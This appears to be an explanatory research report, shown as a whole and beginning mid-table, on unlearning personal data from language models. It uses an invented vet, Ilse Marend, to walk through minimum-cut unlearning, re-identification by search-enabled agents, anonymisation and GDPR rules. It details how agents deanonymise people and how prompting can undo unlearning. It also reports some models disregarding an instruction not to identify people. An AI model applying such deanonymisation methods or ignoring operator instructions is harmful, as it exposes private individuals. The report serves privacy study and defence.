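|---|---|
| Ilse is married to Jonas | 0.90 |
| Jonas lives in Oldermark | 0.60 |
| Ilse runs the clinic | 0.50 |
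| The clinic is in Oldermark | 0.95 |

A cut is a set of links whose deletion leaves no route from one end to the other. Here the developer has to delete at least one link from each chain, which can be done in four ways:

| Links deleted | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Jonas's town, Ilse's clinic | 1.10 |
| Ilse's marriage, Ilse's clinic | 1.40 |
| Jonas's town, the clinic's town | 1.55 |
| Ilse's marriage, the clinic's town | 1.85 |

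The first is the minimum cut, which standard algorithms can find quickly even in large networks where many chains share links. DUMIC adds the target and the facts in the cut to the forget set, and the developer can then use any ordinary unlearning method.

In this example, the minimum cut deletes where Jonas lives, although he didn't ask the developer to forget anything. Deleting only facts about Ilse would have a total weight of 1.4, and her marriage is a fact about Jonas too. The weights reflect how strongly each fact is stored in the model, regardless of whom it concerns. A developer could correct for this by multiplying the weights of facts that don't involve Ilse by a fixed factor. With any factor above 1.5, Jonas's town would have a higher weight than the marriage, and the minimum cut would contain only facts about Ilse.

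That choice would also protect her better against someone with other sources. After the other cut, the model can still reveal that she is married to Jonas, and a user who finds his address elsewhere can complete the chain. If the model has lost both the marriage and her connection with the clinic, neither chain has a starting point. DUMIC's calculation doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only what someone could infer from the model's own facts.

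### How well minimum cuts work

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC with facts from the seven Harry Potter novels, which Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B probably encountered in training. They extracted 4,122 relations among 1,862 characters and other entities. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains as targets. One such fact might be that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from both being children of Arthur Weasley.

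Their effectiveness score measures how much the model's confidence in the supporting chains falls. The confidence in a chain is the lowest confidence among its facts, so the chain through Jonas starts at 0.6. If the model's confidence in his town falls to 0.15 and the marriage is unaffected, the chain scores 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75. A chain scores 1 if the model wrongly answers a question about any of its facts. The researchers average these scores over all the chains for a target, then over all targets.

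To measure damage, they asked about 30 neighbouring facts for each target and counted how often the model gave the same answer as before unlearning. The table shows the results for NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set.

| Facts unlearned | Gemma: effectiveness | Gemma: local knowledge kept | Qwen: effectiveness | Qwen: local knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
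| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma broke nearly every chain but changed about four-fifths of its answers to neighbouring questions. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but achieved only about a third of the possible gain in effectiveness, compared with more than four-fifths in Qwen.

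Some of the gain in effectiveness from 0.555 to 0.883 came from a larger forget set, because the minimum cut increased the number of examples for Qwen from 100 to 236. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set to 236 examples as well, its effectiveness rose to 0.716. Choosing the right supporting facts therefore accounts for only about half of the gain.

DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. In Qwen, its average effectiveness over five unlearning methods was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The worst of the five methods fell to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the chains for the additional targets. A developer with thousands of requests like Ilse's would probably face the same problem on a larger scale. The requests would probably also conflict, because one person's supporting fact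 may be something another person wants the model to keep.

The effectiveness score doesn't measure how often someone could infer a target, because the researchers didn't ask any person or model to try. Averaging over chains can also hide a complete failure. If the developer breaks the chain through the clinic but not the one through Jonas, Ilse's town scores 0.5, although a user can infer it as easily as before. A score based on the strongest remaining chain would be better for her purposes.

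The measure of local knowledge is also incomplete because it excludes the supporting facts themselves. Deleting Jonas's town wouldn't count as damage, so a developer would have to ask about Jonas separately to discover that the model had lost this fact.

Nobody has shown how these results would apply to a person as obscure as Ilse. She probably has far fewer supporting chains than a character in a famous series of novels, so a developer would have less to remove. But the model may have low confidence in each fact about her, and DUMIC discards facts below its confidence threshold. Wei and colleagues found that such facts can still help a judge infer the target.

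### Deleting links without deleting attributes

Each fact to be deleted links two things, and deleting it should remove only that link. Deleting the fact that Ilse runs the clinic should not affect the model's information about where the clinic is or what a vet does. Similarly, the developer can delete the links from Ilse to "vet", "1968" and "Oldermark", the attributes that single her out, without deleting the model's information about vets, the year 1968 or the town.

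Deleting the attributes would also break the chains, but it would do far more damage to the model's other knowledge. Oldermark has 20,000 inhabitants, and on the figures used earlier the country has about 5,000 vets and 125,000 people born in 1968. Without the concept "Oldermark", the model could no longer connect any resident with the town or answer questions about its schools and history. Without "vet", it would be less able to help a user work out whom to call about a sick dog. Users could also still describe the missing concept in other words.

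Dahal and colleagues give some idea of how hard such deletions would be. They tried to remove both Wikidata facts and common-sense links, such as what an object is for. The common-sense links were much harder to remove, and the method that suppressed them best left the model largely unable to answer questions it should still have answered.

Even when a developer targets only a link, training may damage the attribute as well. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris. To make "Paris" less likely in that sentence, the model could lose the link between Paris and France, but it could also lose part of what "capital" means. The change affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly as the fact about France. Unlearning "Ilse Marend works as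 a vet" could similarly make the model less likely to say that anybody works as a vet.

One remedy is to find the patterns that many texts share, in the activations and the training signal, and remove them before calculating the change to the weights. What remains should be specific to the unwanted fact. Removing hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B this way disrupted the model's general performance about 30 times less than the best alternative did.

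The best results came from looking for common patterns in the forget set itself. That could fail for Ilse, because every text in her forget set would be about her. The shared patterns would include the model's representation of her, and the method would protect it. A developer would probably have to look for common patterns in texts about many people instead.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether shared representations cause this kind of damage. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying how far each one separated biology from other subjects, and then unlearned biology in all six. Under two of the three unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. The difference was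 much smaller under the third method. The training procedure may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same.

During training, a developer can separate a large subject like biology from other subjects. Facts about Ilse would be much harder to separate, especially if the model represents her only through features it also uses for other people.

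The damage can also reach people with no obvious connection to her. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that removing one entity can impair a model's knowledge of others whose representations overlap with that entity's, even when the entities seem unrelated in meaning. Testing only Jonas and the other vets in Oldermark could therefore miss some of the harm.

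Connections between facts can also affect which of them survive. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), models recalled well-connected facts better than others before unlearning. In all eight combinations of model and subject, those facts were the least likely to survive a form of gradient ascent. The researchers suggest that the method repeatedly disturbed weights shared by many facts in the forget set. If this holds for people, Ilse's job might disappear sooner than an isolated detail such as her bankruptcy, and a test of the job alone would overstate how much the model had forgotten.

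The developer may not have to delete all of Ilse's links. Suppose someone has an unnamed medical record for a woman born in 1968 who works as a vet in Oldermark, and asks the model about Ilse to see whether the record could be hers. If the model gives her sex, birth year and job but not her town, those details would fit about 31 other people in the country. If it also gives the town, the expected number falls to 0.06. Deleting the link to Oldermark would therefore protect her considerably, but only if the chains through Jonas and the clinic no longer lead to the town.

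## Re-identification by models that can search the web

Suppose a developer has deleted Ilse Marend's link to Oldermark from a model's weights, along with the chains through Jonas and the clinic. If a user describes her and turns on web search, the model can still find her name on her practice's website.

Several studies from 2026 measured how often models can identify people in this way. They tested ordinary models, not unlearned ones, so they can't show how well any unlearning method works. They do show how much models can find on the web, and one also shows how often models can name people without search, which is the part unlearning could change.

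### Interviews based on real people

The most detailed of these tests, in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), started with 822 real people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about their work. Language models collected details from those pages and wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. About half of the details appeared in the interviews, some only indirectly. Reviewers then removed direct identifiers, including all personal names, the titles of speakers' own works and the names of companies they had founded. An interview with Ilse could still mention that she is a vet in Oldermark who took over her father's clinic, but not the clinic's name.

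Wen and Li told 15 configurations of language models to identify the speakers. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, with or without search. Those with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and Wen and Li hid all search results that came from the Reddit forum. They tested four of the models both with and without search.

The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the interviews, taking an average of 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Two of the five used models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. With search turned off, these two models and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15 to 28 per cent of the people. An older model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named 2.8 per cent.

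These figures count a response as correct if any name in it is right, and the models often listed several. In six of the stronger configurations, only 18 to 45 per cent of the names were right. However, the models rated their confidence in each name, and 89 to 97 per cent of the names that these six gave with high confidence were right. A user could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

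Some models' confidence was less reliable without search. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash was most confident in a name, the name was right 99 per cent of the time with search and 55 per cent without it. A model that can't find Ilse might confidently name another vet and so link that vet to her bankruptcy.

### Recall and discovery

A model with search can produce a person's name from its weights or read it on a web page. Wen and Li distinguished the two by comparing when the name first appeared in a search result with when the model first used it in a query.

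If the model's first query is "Ilse Marend vet Oldermark", it had her name before it read any search results. Wen and Li call this corroboration, because the model is checking the name. If it first searches for "animal clinic Oldermark", finds her name on a page and only then searches for the name, they call it discovery. Models sometimes send several queries at once, before seeing any results, so a name that first appears in a query and a result in the same round counts as corroboration.

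To check this method, the researchers took the interviews that two models had identified correctly and gave them to the same models again without search.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration, share of all interviews | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 81% | 80% |
| Discovery, share of all interviews | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 25% | 18% |

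In the remaining correct cases, the models never searched for the person's name.

The large difference between the second and fourth rows supports the method, but the division between corroboration and discovery isn't exact. In 18 of Kimi K3's 184 corroboration cases, the name was missing from the first queries, so earlier results may have given the model clues without naming the person. Kimi K3 could also name the person without search in a quarter of its discovery cases.

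Unlearning addresses recall but not discovery. If a developer made Kimi K3 forget all 822 people without affecting its ability to search, it could probably still name the person in the interviews where it had needed search to do so. These make up three-quarters of the discovery cases, or about 14 per cent of all interviews. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figure is about 17 per cent. The true figures would probably be higher, because the models could also search for the people they had forgotten. Unlearning would make even less difference to the two Gemini configurations and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, for which discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration.

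Discovery depends mainly on finding the right page. Once a person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified that person in 91.2 per cent of cases, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53.3 per cent of the interviews. Keeping a page about Ilse out of the search results could therefore protect her in a way that changing a model's weights can't.

European law already partly provides for this. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) cites a 2014 ruling in which the EU's highest court told Google to remove an old newspaper notice about a man's debt from its results. Ilse could make a similar request about the report of her bankruptcy. But that ruling concerns searches for a person's name, so a search for "Oldermark vet bankruptcy 2009" might still bring up the report.

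A model that has unlearned Ilse Marend can also recover facts about her by searching the web for her name. Paleka and colleagues built an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, and gave it the names of volunteers. The agent answered intrusive questions about their families, relationships and locations as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. It worked out one home address from the abbreviation in a family's email domain.

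### Unlearned models with memory and search

One study, *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), did give unlearned models access to other information. The researchers used three unlearning methods to make two models forget ten of TOFU's 200 fictional authors. They then added a memory, which inserts stored notes into the prompt, and a tool that searched a fixed set of pages. Their score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

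One of the three unlearning methods reduced Qwen3-8B's score for the forgotten authors from 43.6 to 16.8 per cent, the lowest of the three. When the same model could use both memory and search, it scored 36.9 per cent, the highest of the three. The method that seemed best in tests of the model alone was therefore the worst when the model could also search.

This result is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the notes and pages covered the forgotten authors. If they didn't, the notes may have raised the score by showing the model how such answers are usually worded. Search alone lowered the scores for both forgotten and remembered authors, partly because Qwen3-8B often returned an empty answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an unlearned model could recover if it used search well. The questions also weren't designed to test whether a model can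 identify someone from a description.

### People who are easy to find

The people in AgentDoxx had all published a lot about themselves, and the interviews drew on pages that the models could find. Wen and Li warn that their results don't apply to the population as a whole. They also tested models on 1,250 real interviews about AI that Anthropic had published after redacting some details. They found likely names for 43 of the speakers, or 3.4 per cent, by requiring consistent answers over repeated runs. Nobody has confirmed these names, and the models may have missed others.

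Scientists were easier to identify than other workers in those interviews because they described research they had published. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 interviews that mentioned specific publications and found the publication in six. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names, nine of which the team judged to be right. Its precision (the share of proposed names that were right) was therefore 82 per cent, and its recall (the share of people it named correctly) was 27 per cent.

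Lermen and colleagues ran a larger test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They could check the answers because these users had made their identities public by linking their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 per cent at a precision of 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

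People who link their accounts to their real names probably take less care to hide their identity than other users. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The researchers also couldn't separate what the models found by searching from what they recalled from training, since most models were probably trained on Hacker News.

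Some people with a public profile are much harder to find than others. On average, the configurations in AgentDoxx confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of professors but only 6 per cent of actors. According to Wen and Li, this is because a professor's institution, subject and publications together fit only one person, while many actors share each film credit. Ilse has a practice website and a newspaper story about her, so she may be easier to find than most people in Oldermark.

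#### When the right person isn't there

Lermen and colleagues also tested matching without web search. They gave a system 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found 45.1 per cent of them at a precision of 99 per cent, while a method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1 per cent. At a precision of 90 per cent, recall fell only from 68 to 55 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 1,000 to 89,000.

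In this test, every LinkedIn profile had a matching account. In practice, many of the people somebody looks for won't be among the candidates, which lowers the precision. Let π be the share of searches for which the right person is among the candidates. In those searches, the system names the right person with probability T and a wrong one with probability M. In the other searches, it names somebody anyway with probability F. Then

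precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 0.5, M is 0.02 and F is 0.01. Precision is 96 per cent if the right person is always present, but falls to 33 per cent if they are present in only one search in 100.

A system can limit false matches by answering only when it is very confident. From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that such a system would still find 9 per cent of people with 90 per cent precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match. But that would require no more than about one false match per million searches, and they tested only 5,000 searches without a match, which is far too few to measure such a low rate.

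### Linkage during ordinary tasks

A model may identify somebody even if the user hasn't asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of tables, each with ten invented records. Only one table in each pair identified the people in it, and exactly one person was in both. The user either asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write product reviews spend more, or asked the model to find the person in both tables.

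The next table shows how often the models linked the two records. Each range covers three kinds of clue, with 20 pairs of tables for each kind.

| Model | Ordinary question | Request to find a match |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25–50% | 40–65% |
| GPT-5 | 0–25% | 80–90% |
| Claude 4.5 | 70–80% | 85–100% |

The people were invented and the models had no web search, so the link came entirely from the user's tables, and unlearning would make no difference. If a clinic's manager gave a model a staff list and a set of medical records with the names removed, the model might point out which record is Ilse's while answering a question about sick leave.

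Ko and colleagues also tested a model with web search on 40 real search histories from a set that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006. They chose histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests and left out those in which users had identified themselves. The model named ten people whom the researchers could match to public records. In a set of 30 chatbot conversations, it named one. Ko and colleagues point out that such cases show that this kind of linkage happens, but not how often.

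### Changing the text

An organisation can try to remove identifying clues from interviews or records before publishing them. Wen and Li tested several ways of doing this on 143 of their interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had identified, so re-identification accuracy was already high before any changes.

| Change to the interview | Mean accuracy | Characters changed |
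|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Named entities masked | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Named entities masked, text paraphrased | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| False attribute values | 34.2% | 0.85% |

Many organisations use software to mask named entities before they release text, replacing names, places, dates and similar details with placeholders. After masking, at least one configuration could still identify 85.3 per cent of the speakers. Much of the identifying information is in ordinary words. For example, "I took over my father's animal clinic and lost it a year later" contains no named entity, but it may fit only one vet in the region.

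Replacing details with plausible false ones, such as a different birth year for Ilse, more than halved the mean accuracy. It stopped every configuration from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. In the others, the false details often contradicted the rest of the text or left enough true details to search for. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right name as their answer. False details also make the interviews less useful to readers, who can't tell which statements to trust.

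Wen and Li trained a small model to find the passages to remove, using records of successful identifications that included the searches the larger models had made. Removing these passages reduced identification accuracy almost as much as inserting false details did.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) goes further by looking for the details that could identify each speaker. The method starts with eight standard attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth, and a model with web search adds others that it flags as identifying. Another model rewrites the text until it can no longer infer these attributes. The software then replaces only the passages that changed and selects the version that reveals least.

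They tested this on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose speakers a model had already identified. The ranges cover the results from three models that tried to identify the speakers again, and the last column shows how much of the information useful to researchers remained.

| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities masked | 26–40 | 95.6% |
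| Rewritten, eight standard attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| Rewritten, attributes chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Choosing attributes for each speaker gave better protection than the standard list alone and kept about as much information. A standard list would include Ilse's job and town but might miss the bankruptcy or the fact that she inherited the clinic.

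The last row uses differential privacy, which limits how much the original word can change the probability of any output to a factor of e^ε, as in the definition of approximate unlearning. The strictest setting used an ε of 10 for each token, which allows a factor of about 22,000. Even this weak formal guarantee required so many random replacements that the text became useless.

These methods protect people in text that somebody is about to publish. A newspaper could use them on a story about Ilse's bankruptcy, which would also keep the removed details out of future training data. The methods can't protect her from a user who already knows her job, town and birth year and types them into the prompt.

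### Telling the model not to identify people

A company that runs a model can also instruct it not to identify anyone. When Wen and Li did this with the same 143 interviews, mean accuracy fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. But the effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting never gave the right name, whereas Llama 4 Maverick still named somebody in 139 interviews and was right slightly more often than without the instruction.

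Wen and Li then found that, for 37 per cent of the 989 responses that named nobody, the person's name had appeared in the model's search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never gave the correct name, although the name appeared in its results for 62 per cent of all the interviews. Of the responses without a name, 58 per cent still described the person in detail, including their employer or field of research. A user could often find the name by searching for that description.

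Such instructions can also make a model less useful. Ko and colleagues tested one in a setting where the user named a person and asked the model to find the matching nameless record. Linkage by Claude 4.5 fell from 98 to 3 per cent, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 99 to 45 per cent. GPT-5's linkage fell from 85 to 2 per cent, but its completion rate fell by only 5 percentage points.

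An instruction that stops a model from giving a name it has found resembles suppression in the weights, because the system still has the information that its answer hides. After suppression, that information remains in the weights, and a tester may need to train the model further to reveal it, as Chen and colleagues did. With an instruction, it may be in the search results, where a tester can read it. The instruction also protects the person only as long as it stays in place and the model follows it.

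The search log could also help test whether unlearning has worked. Suppose an unlearned model is given a description of Ilse and responds that it can't identify her, but its first query was "Ilse Marend Oldermark". It had no search results yet, so it must have recalled or inferred her name. If the unlearned model makes such queries much more often than a model that never read about her, its weights still link her name to her description.

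## Which standard an unlearned model should meet

In the invented audit of Ilse Marend's case, the retrained reference model, which had never read the documents in her forget set, gave her first name or surname in 8 answers out of 100 when the tester supplied all five details. One unlearned model did so in 7 answers, and another, whose developer had blocked her name, never did. Which unlearned model did better depends on whether the standard is to say nothing about her, to match the reference model, or to give nobody a realistic way to single her out.

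### Silence

Silence is the easiest standard to explain to Ilse. It is also the easiest to check, because a tester only has to read the model's answers. It covers information about her from every source, including guesses and web pages.

A 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain results from people in the EU who search for a person's name. Bogen and colleagues note that it did not necessarily require Google to delete the stored data, and they consider output suppression the closest equivalent for a language model.

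However, to hide something, an operator has to keep a record of it. A filter that blocks "Ilse Marend" needs only her name, but one that blocks answers about "the Oldermark vet who lost her practice in 2009" has to recognise her from a description, so the operator probably needs a file listing her town, job, birth year and bankruptcy. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that a filter that removes pictures of Spiderman needs information about what he looks like.

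A refusal can also reveal information. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that when a model refuses to explain a chemical recipe, a malicious user may learn which recipes are useful. Oldermark has ten vets. If a user asks about each of them and the model refuses only for Ilse, the user can guess that she asked the developer to forget her. The answer "I have no information about her" hides her request better, if the model gives the same answer about some of the other nine.

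Silence about Ilse also blocks harmless answers. A dog owner could no longer get the phone number of her practice from the model, and the model would stop answering questions about other women called Ilse Marend. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

### Matching the retrained model

Most formal work on unlearning uses the retrained reference model as its standard. An unlearning method meets this standard, with tolerances ε and δ, if for every set S of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model is in S is at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model is in S, plus δ. The same must hold with the two models exchanged.

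Because S can be any set, the inequality limits every possible test of the models. Suppose a test for models once trained on Ilse's data wrongly flags 5 per cent of the retrained ones. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it can correctly flag at most 1.105 × 5 + 1 ≈ 6.5 per cent of the unlearned ones, which is hardly better than flagging models at random.

The same limits apply to the audit. If retrained models name Ilse in 8 per cent of answers, unlearned models may do so in at most 1.105 × 8 + 1 ≈ 9.8 per cent. Swapping the retrained and unlearned models in the inequality gives a minimum of (8 − 1) / 1.105 ≈ 6.3 per cent. A rate of 7 per cent falls within this range, but 52 per cent is far too high and zero is too low, so a model that meets the standard of silence fails this one. These rates are averages over many training runs, so an audit of one model can only suggest whether the procedure meets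 the standard.

An advantage of this standard is that the developer only has to undo the effect of using Ilse's data, and doesn't have to guess what an attacker might know. The standard also requires the model to retain information about other people, because a model that can no longer name Pieter Marend or the other vets differs from the reference model and so fails.

The formula's main weakness is that it takes the forget set as given. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with somebody who wants a developer to remove their pictures from an image model's training data. The developer could remove only pictures of that person alone, or also family photographs, or even pictures with the person in the background. In Ilse's case, the doubtful documents might include a profile of her father that mentions her once and the newspaper story that leaves out her name. Each choice defines a different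 reference model, and an unlearned model can match one but not another.

A model can reproduce what the obvious documents contained even if it was never trained on them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Those pictures included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, from places such as Disney World, but no unlicensed copyrighted images of him. The model can still produce a recognisable likeness when a user enters "Mickey Mouse".

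### Defining a concept anew

Shumailov and colleagues argue that even a perfect match with the retrained model may not achieve what a developer wants. In their example, a model has six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. It combines them into animals:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

If a developer perfectly removes the concept of tigers to stop a model from ever reasoning about them, the model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can write in the prompt that a certain animal is a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. The model can then reason about tigers as well as before. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", which would make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

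Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ a set of inputs about the forgotten concept, they write it as

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

The unlearned model behaves like the original when given the right prompt. The paper concludes that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. It covers only content regulation, such as keeping a model from helping to make weapons, and explicitly excludes unlearning for privacy.

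Part of the argument also applies to a person. The model has to keep the concepts "vet", "Oldermark" and "1968" because they are needed for everyone else, just as it has to keep "striped" in the zebra case. A user can define Q as a woman born in 1968 who works as a vet in Oldermark, and the model can infer that she is in her late fifties and has probably studied veterinary medicine.

A big, striped cat is a tiger by definition in this example, so the parts are enough to rebuild the concept, but nothing about being a vet in Oldermark makes somebody's name Ilse Marend. Suppose one woman in 500 is called Ilse and one person in 20,000 is called Marend. A model with no other information has about a one in 10 million chance of guessing both names. If it has learned which first names parents chose in 1968 and which surnames are common in Oldermark, the odds might improve to one in 10,000. To do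 much better, it needs a link between the description and the name in its weights, in the prompt or on the web.

The same is true of her bankruptcy. The model can estimate how often vets go bankrupt, but it can't infer that Q did so in 2009 unless a record of it survives somewhere. So for a person, the argument from shared concepts shows only that a user can rebuild a profile from details they already have, not that unlearning a name or an individual fact is futile.

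A user who types in the whole description has also singled Ilse out before the model answers, since those four attributes probably fit nobody else. No change to the weights could prevent that, but a developer can control whether the model adds a name or another detail that makes her easier to find.

### Learning from a person and learning about people

Some of what a model can infer about Ilse doesn't depend on her data. Its training text might include medical articles reporting that half of all vets over fifty have chronic back pain. If an insurer tells the model that Ilse is a vet in her late fifties and asks about her health, the model could reply that there is an even chance she has chronic back pain. A model retrained without any document about Ilse would give the same reply, because the estimate comes from studies of other vets.

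Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing results based on personal data, separates these two kinds of learning. A training procedure meets the standard if adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any resulting model:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Here A is the training procedure, D the training data, F any one person's data, and D \ F the data without F. This is the condition for unlearning with the unlearning step left out. It limits what the model can learn from Ilse's records, but not what it can learn about vets. The insurer would draw the same conclusion about her back whether or not she had taken part in the studies.

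A model that meets this condition for all of Ilse's data already matches the retrained model, so the developer could leave it unchanged when she asks to be forgotten. Bogen and colleagues mention that some people argue this, saying that such training protects a person's privacy even though the data remain in the training set.

Covering all of her data is difficult. If the guarantee applies to single documents, it weakens as the number of documents about the same person grows. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1 for each document, twenty documents about Ilse give a total ε of 2, which allows an outcome to be up to about 7.4 times as likely with her data as without it. To set a limit for each person instead, the developer would have to know which newspaper articles, websites and forum posts are about that person.

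Whether Ilse can object to an inference from other people's data depends on what she wants to prevent. If she objects to a company using her data without her consent, Bogen and colleagues say that retraining the model without that data may be enough, even if it can still draw conclusions about her. If she is worried about what an insurer finds out, retraining doesn't help, and they suggest suppressing the model's answer instead, and deleting the inference if a system has stored it as a new record about her. Privacy regulators in California treat inferred details as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer.

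Some inferences from the retained data are about particular people rather than a population. In the audit, the never-trained model sometimes inferred "Marend" from Pieter Marend's link with the clinic. That link is a fact about one family, and also about Ilse if the retained text mentions that his daughter took over the clinic. In that case, the model was "never trained" on her data only if "her data" is defined narrowly.

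### What European law counts as her data

The GDPR defines personal data broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A newspaper story about an unnamed vet is therefore Ilse's personal data if somebody can realistically work out that it refers to her. A forget set that contains only documents that name her would leave some of her personal data in the training set.

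A means of identification counts only if somebody is reasonably likely to use it. Under Recital 26, that likelihood depends on factors such as how much identification costs, how long it takes, what technology is available now and how that technology is developing.

The EU's highest court explained this test in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The case arose from the forced sale of a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment and sent 1,104 of their comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code instead of a name, and only the Board could link the codes to people. Several people complained that the Board had not told them it would share their comments.

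The judges ruled that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters another way, such as by comparing the comments with other sources. They remained personal data for the Board, which had the key. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, calls this the "relative" approach. The judges also held that the Board's duty to inform people depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), they set aside a lower court's decision in the Board's favour and sent the case back.

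The ruling didn't concern language models, but two of the principles it restates matter for Ilse. First, data that identify nobody by themselves can become personal if the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use them, makes them available to people who have the means to identify somebody. They are then personal for those people and, indirectly, for the controller. A developer who releases a model with a nameless account of Ilse's bankruptcy therefore has to consider whether people outside the organisation could identify her, as well as whether its own staff could.

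The other principle comes from a 2024 case about an EU press release that described a person without naming them. The judges asked whether readers could reasonably identify the person by combining the description with information on the internet. A user with a search engine could do much the same with a model's description of Ilse.

A means of identification doesn't count if the risk of someone being identified that way is insignificant, for example because the law forbids it or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. That exception may now cover fewer cases, since an agent with web search can attempt an identification for a few dollars.

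### When a model is anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied the test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reproduce them. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

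For a model to count as anonymous, the probability of extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model itself must be insignificant, and so must the probability of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board tells authorities to consider, among other things, how unusual the training records are, who has access to the model and what additional information those people might have. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use.

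The Board also draws on older guidance for judging datasets by whether somebody can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. A model that never names Ilse but connects her description with her bankruptcy could still fail on linking or inference.

These conditions have to hold for every person in the training data, so unlearning Ilse alone can't make a model anonymous. The opinion doesn't set out what a developer must do to satisfy one person's erasure request. Applying the same conditions to Ilse alone is a reasonable way to check whether the model still holds her personal data, but it goes beyond what the Board decided.

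Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in a 2024 discussion paper. According to a post on LexBlog, the authority argued that the numbers inside a typical model don't meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people, so the model itself is anonymous even if its developer trained it on personal data. Ilse could then object to what the system outputs but not to what the model stores, so nobody would have to decide what erasing her from the weights means. In the experiments on further training, 50 examples about other people brought back many suppressed personal details, which is evidence against this view for at least some models.

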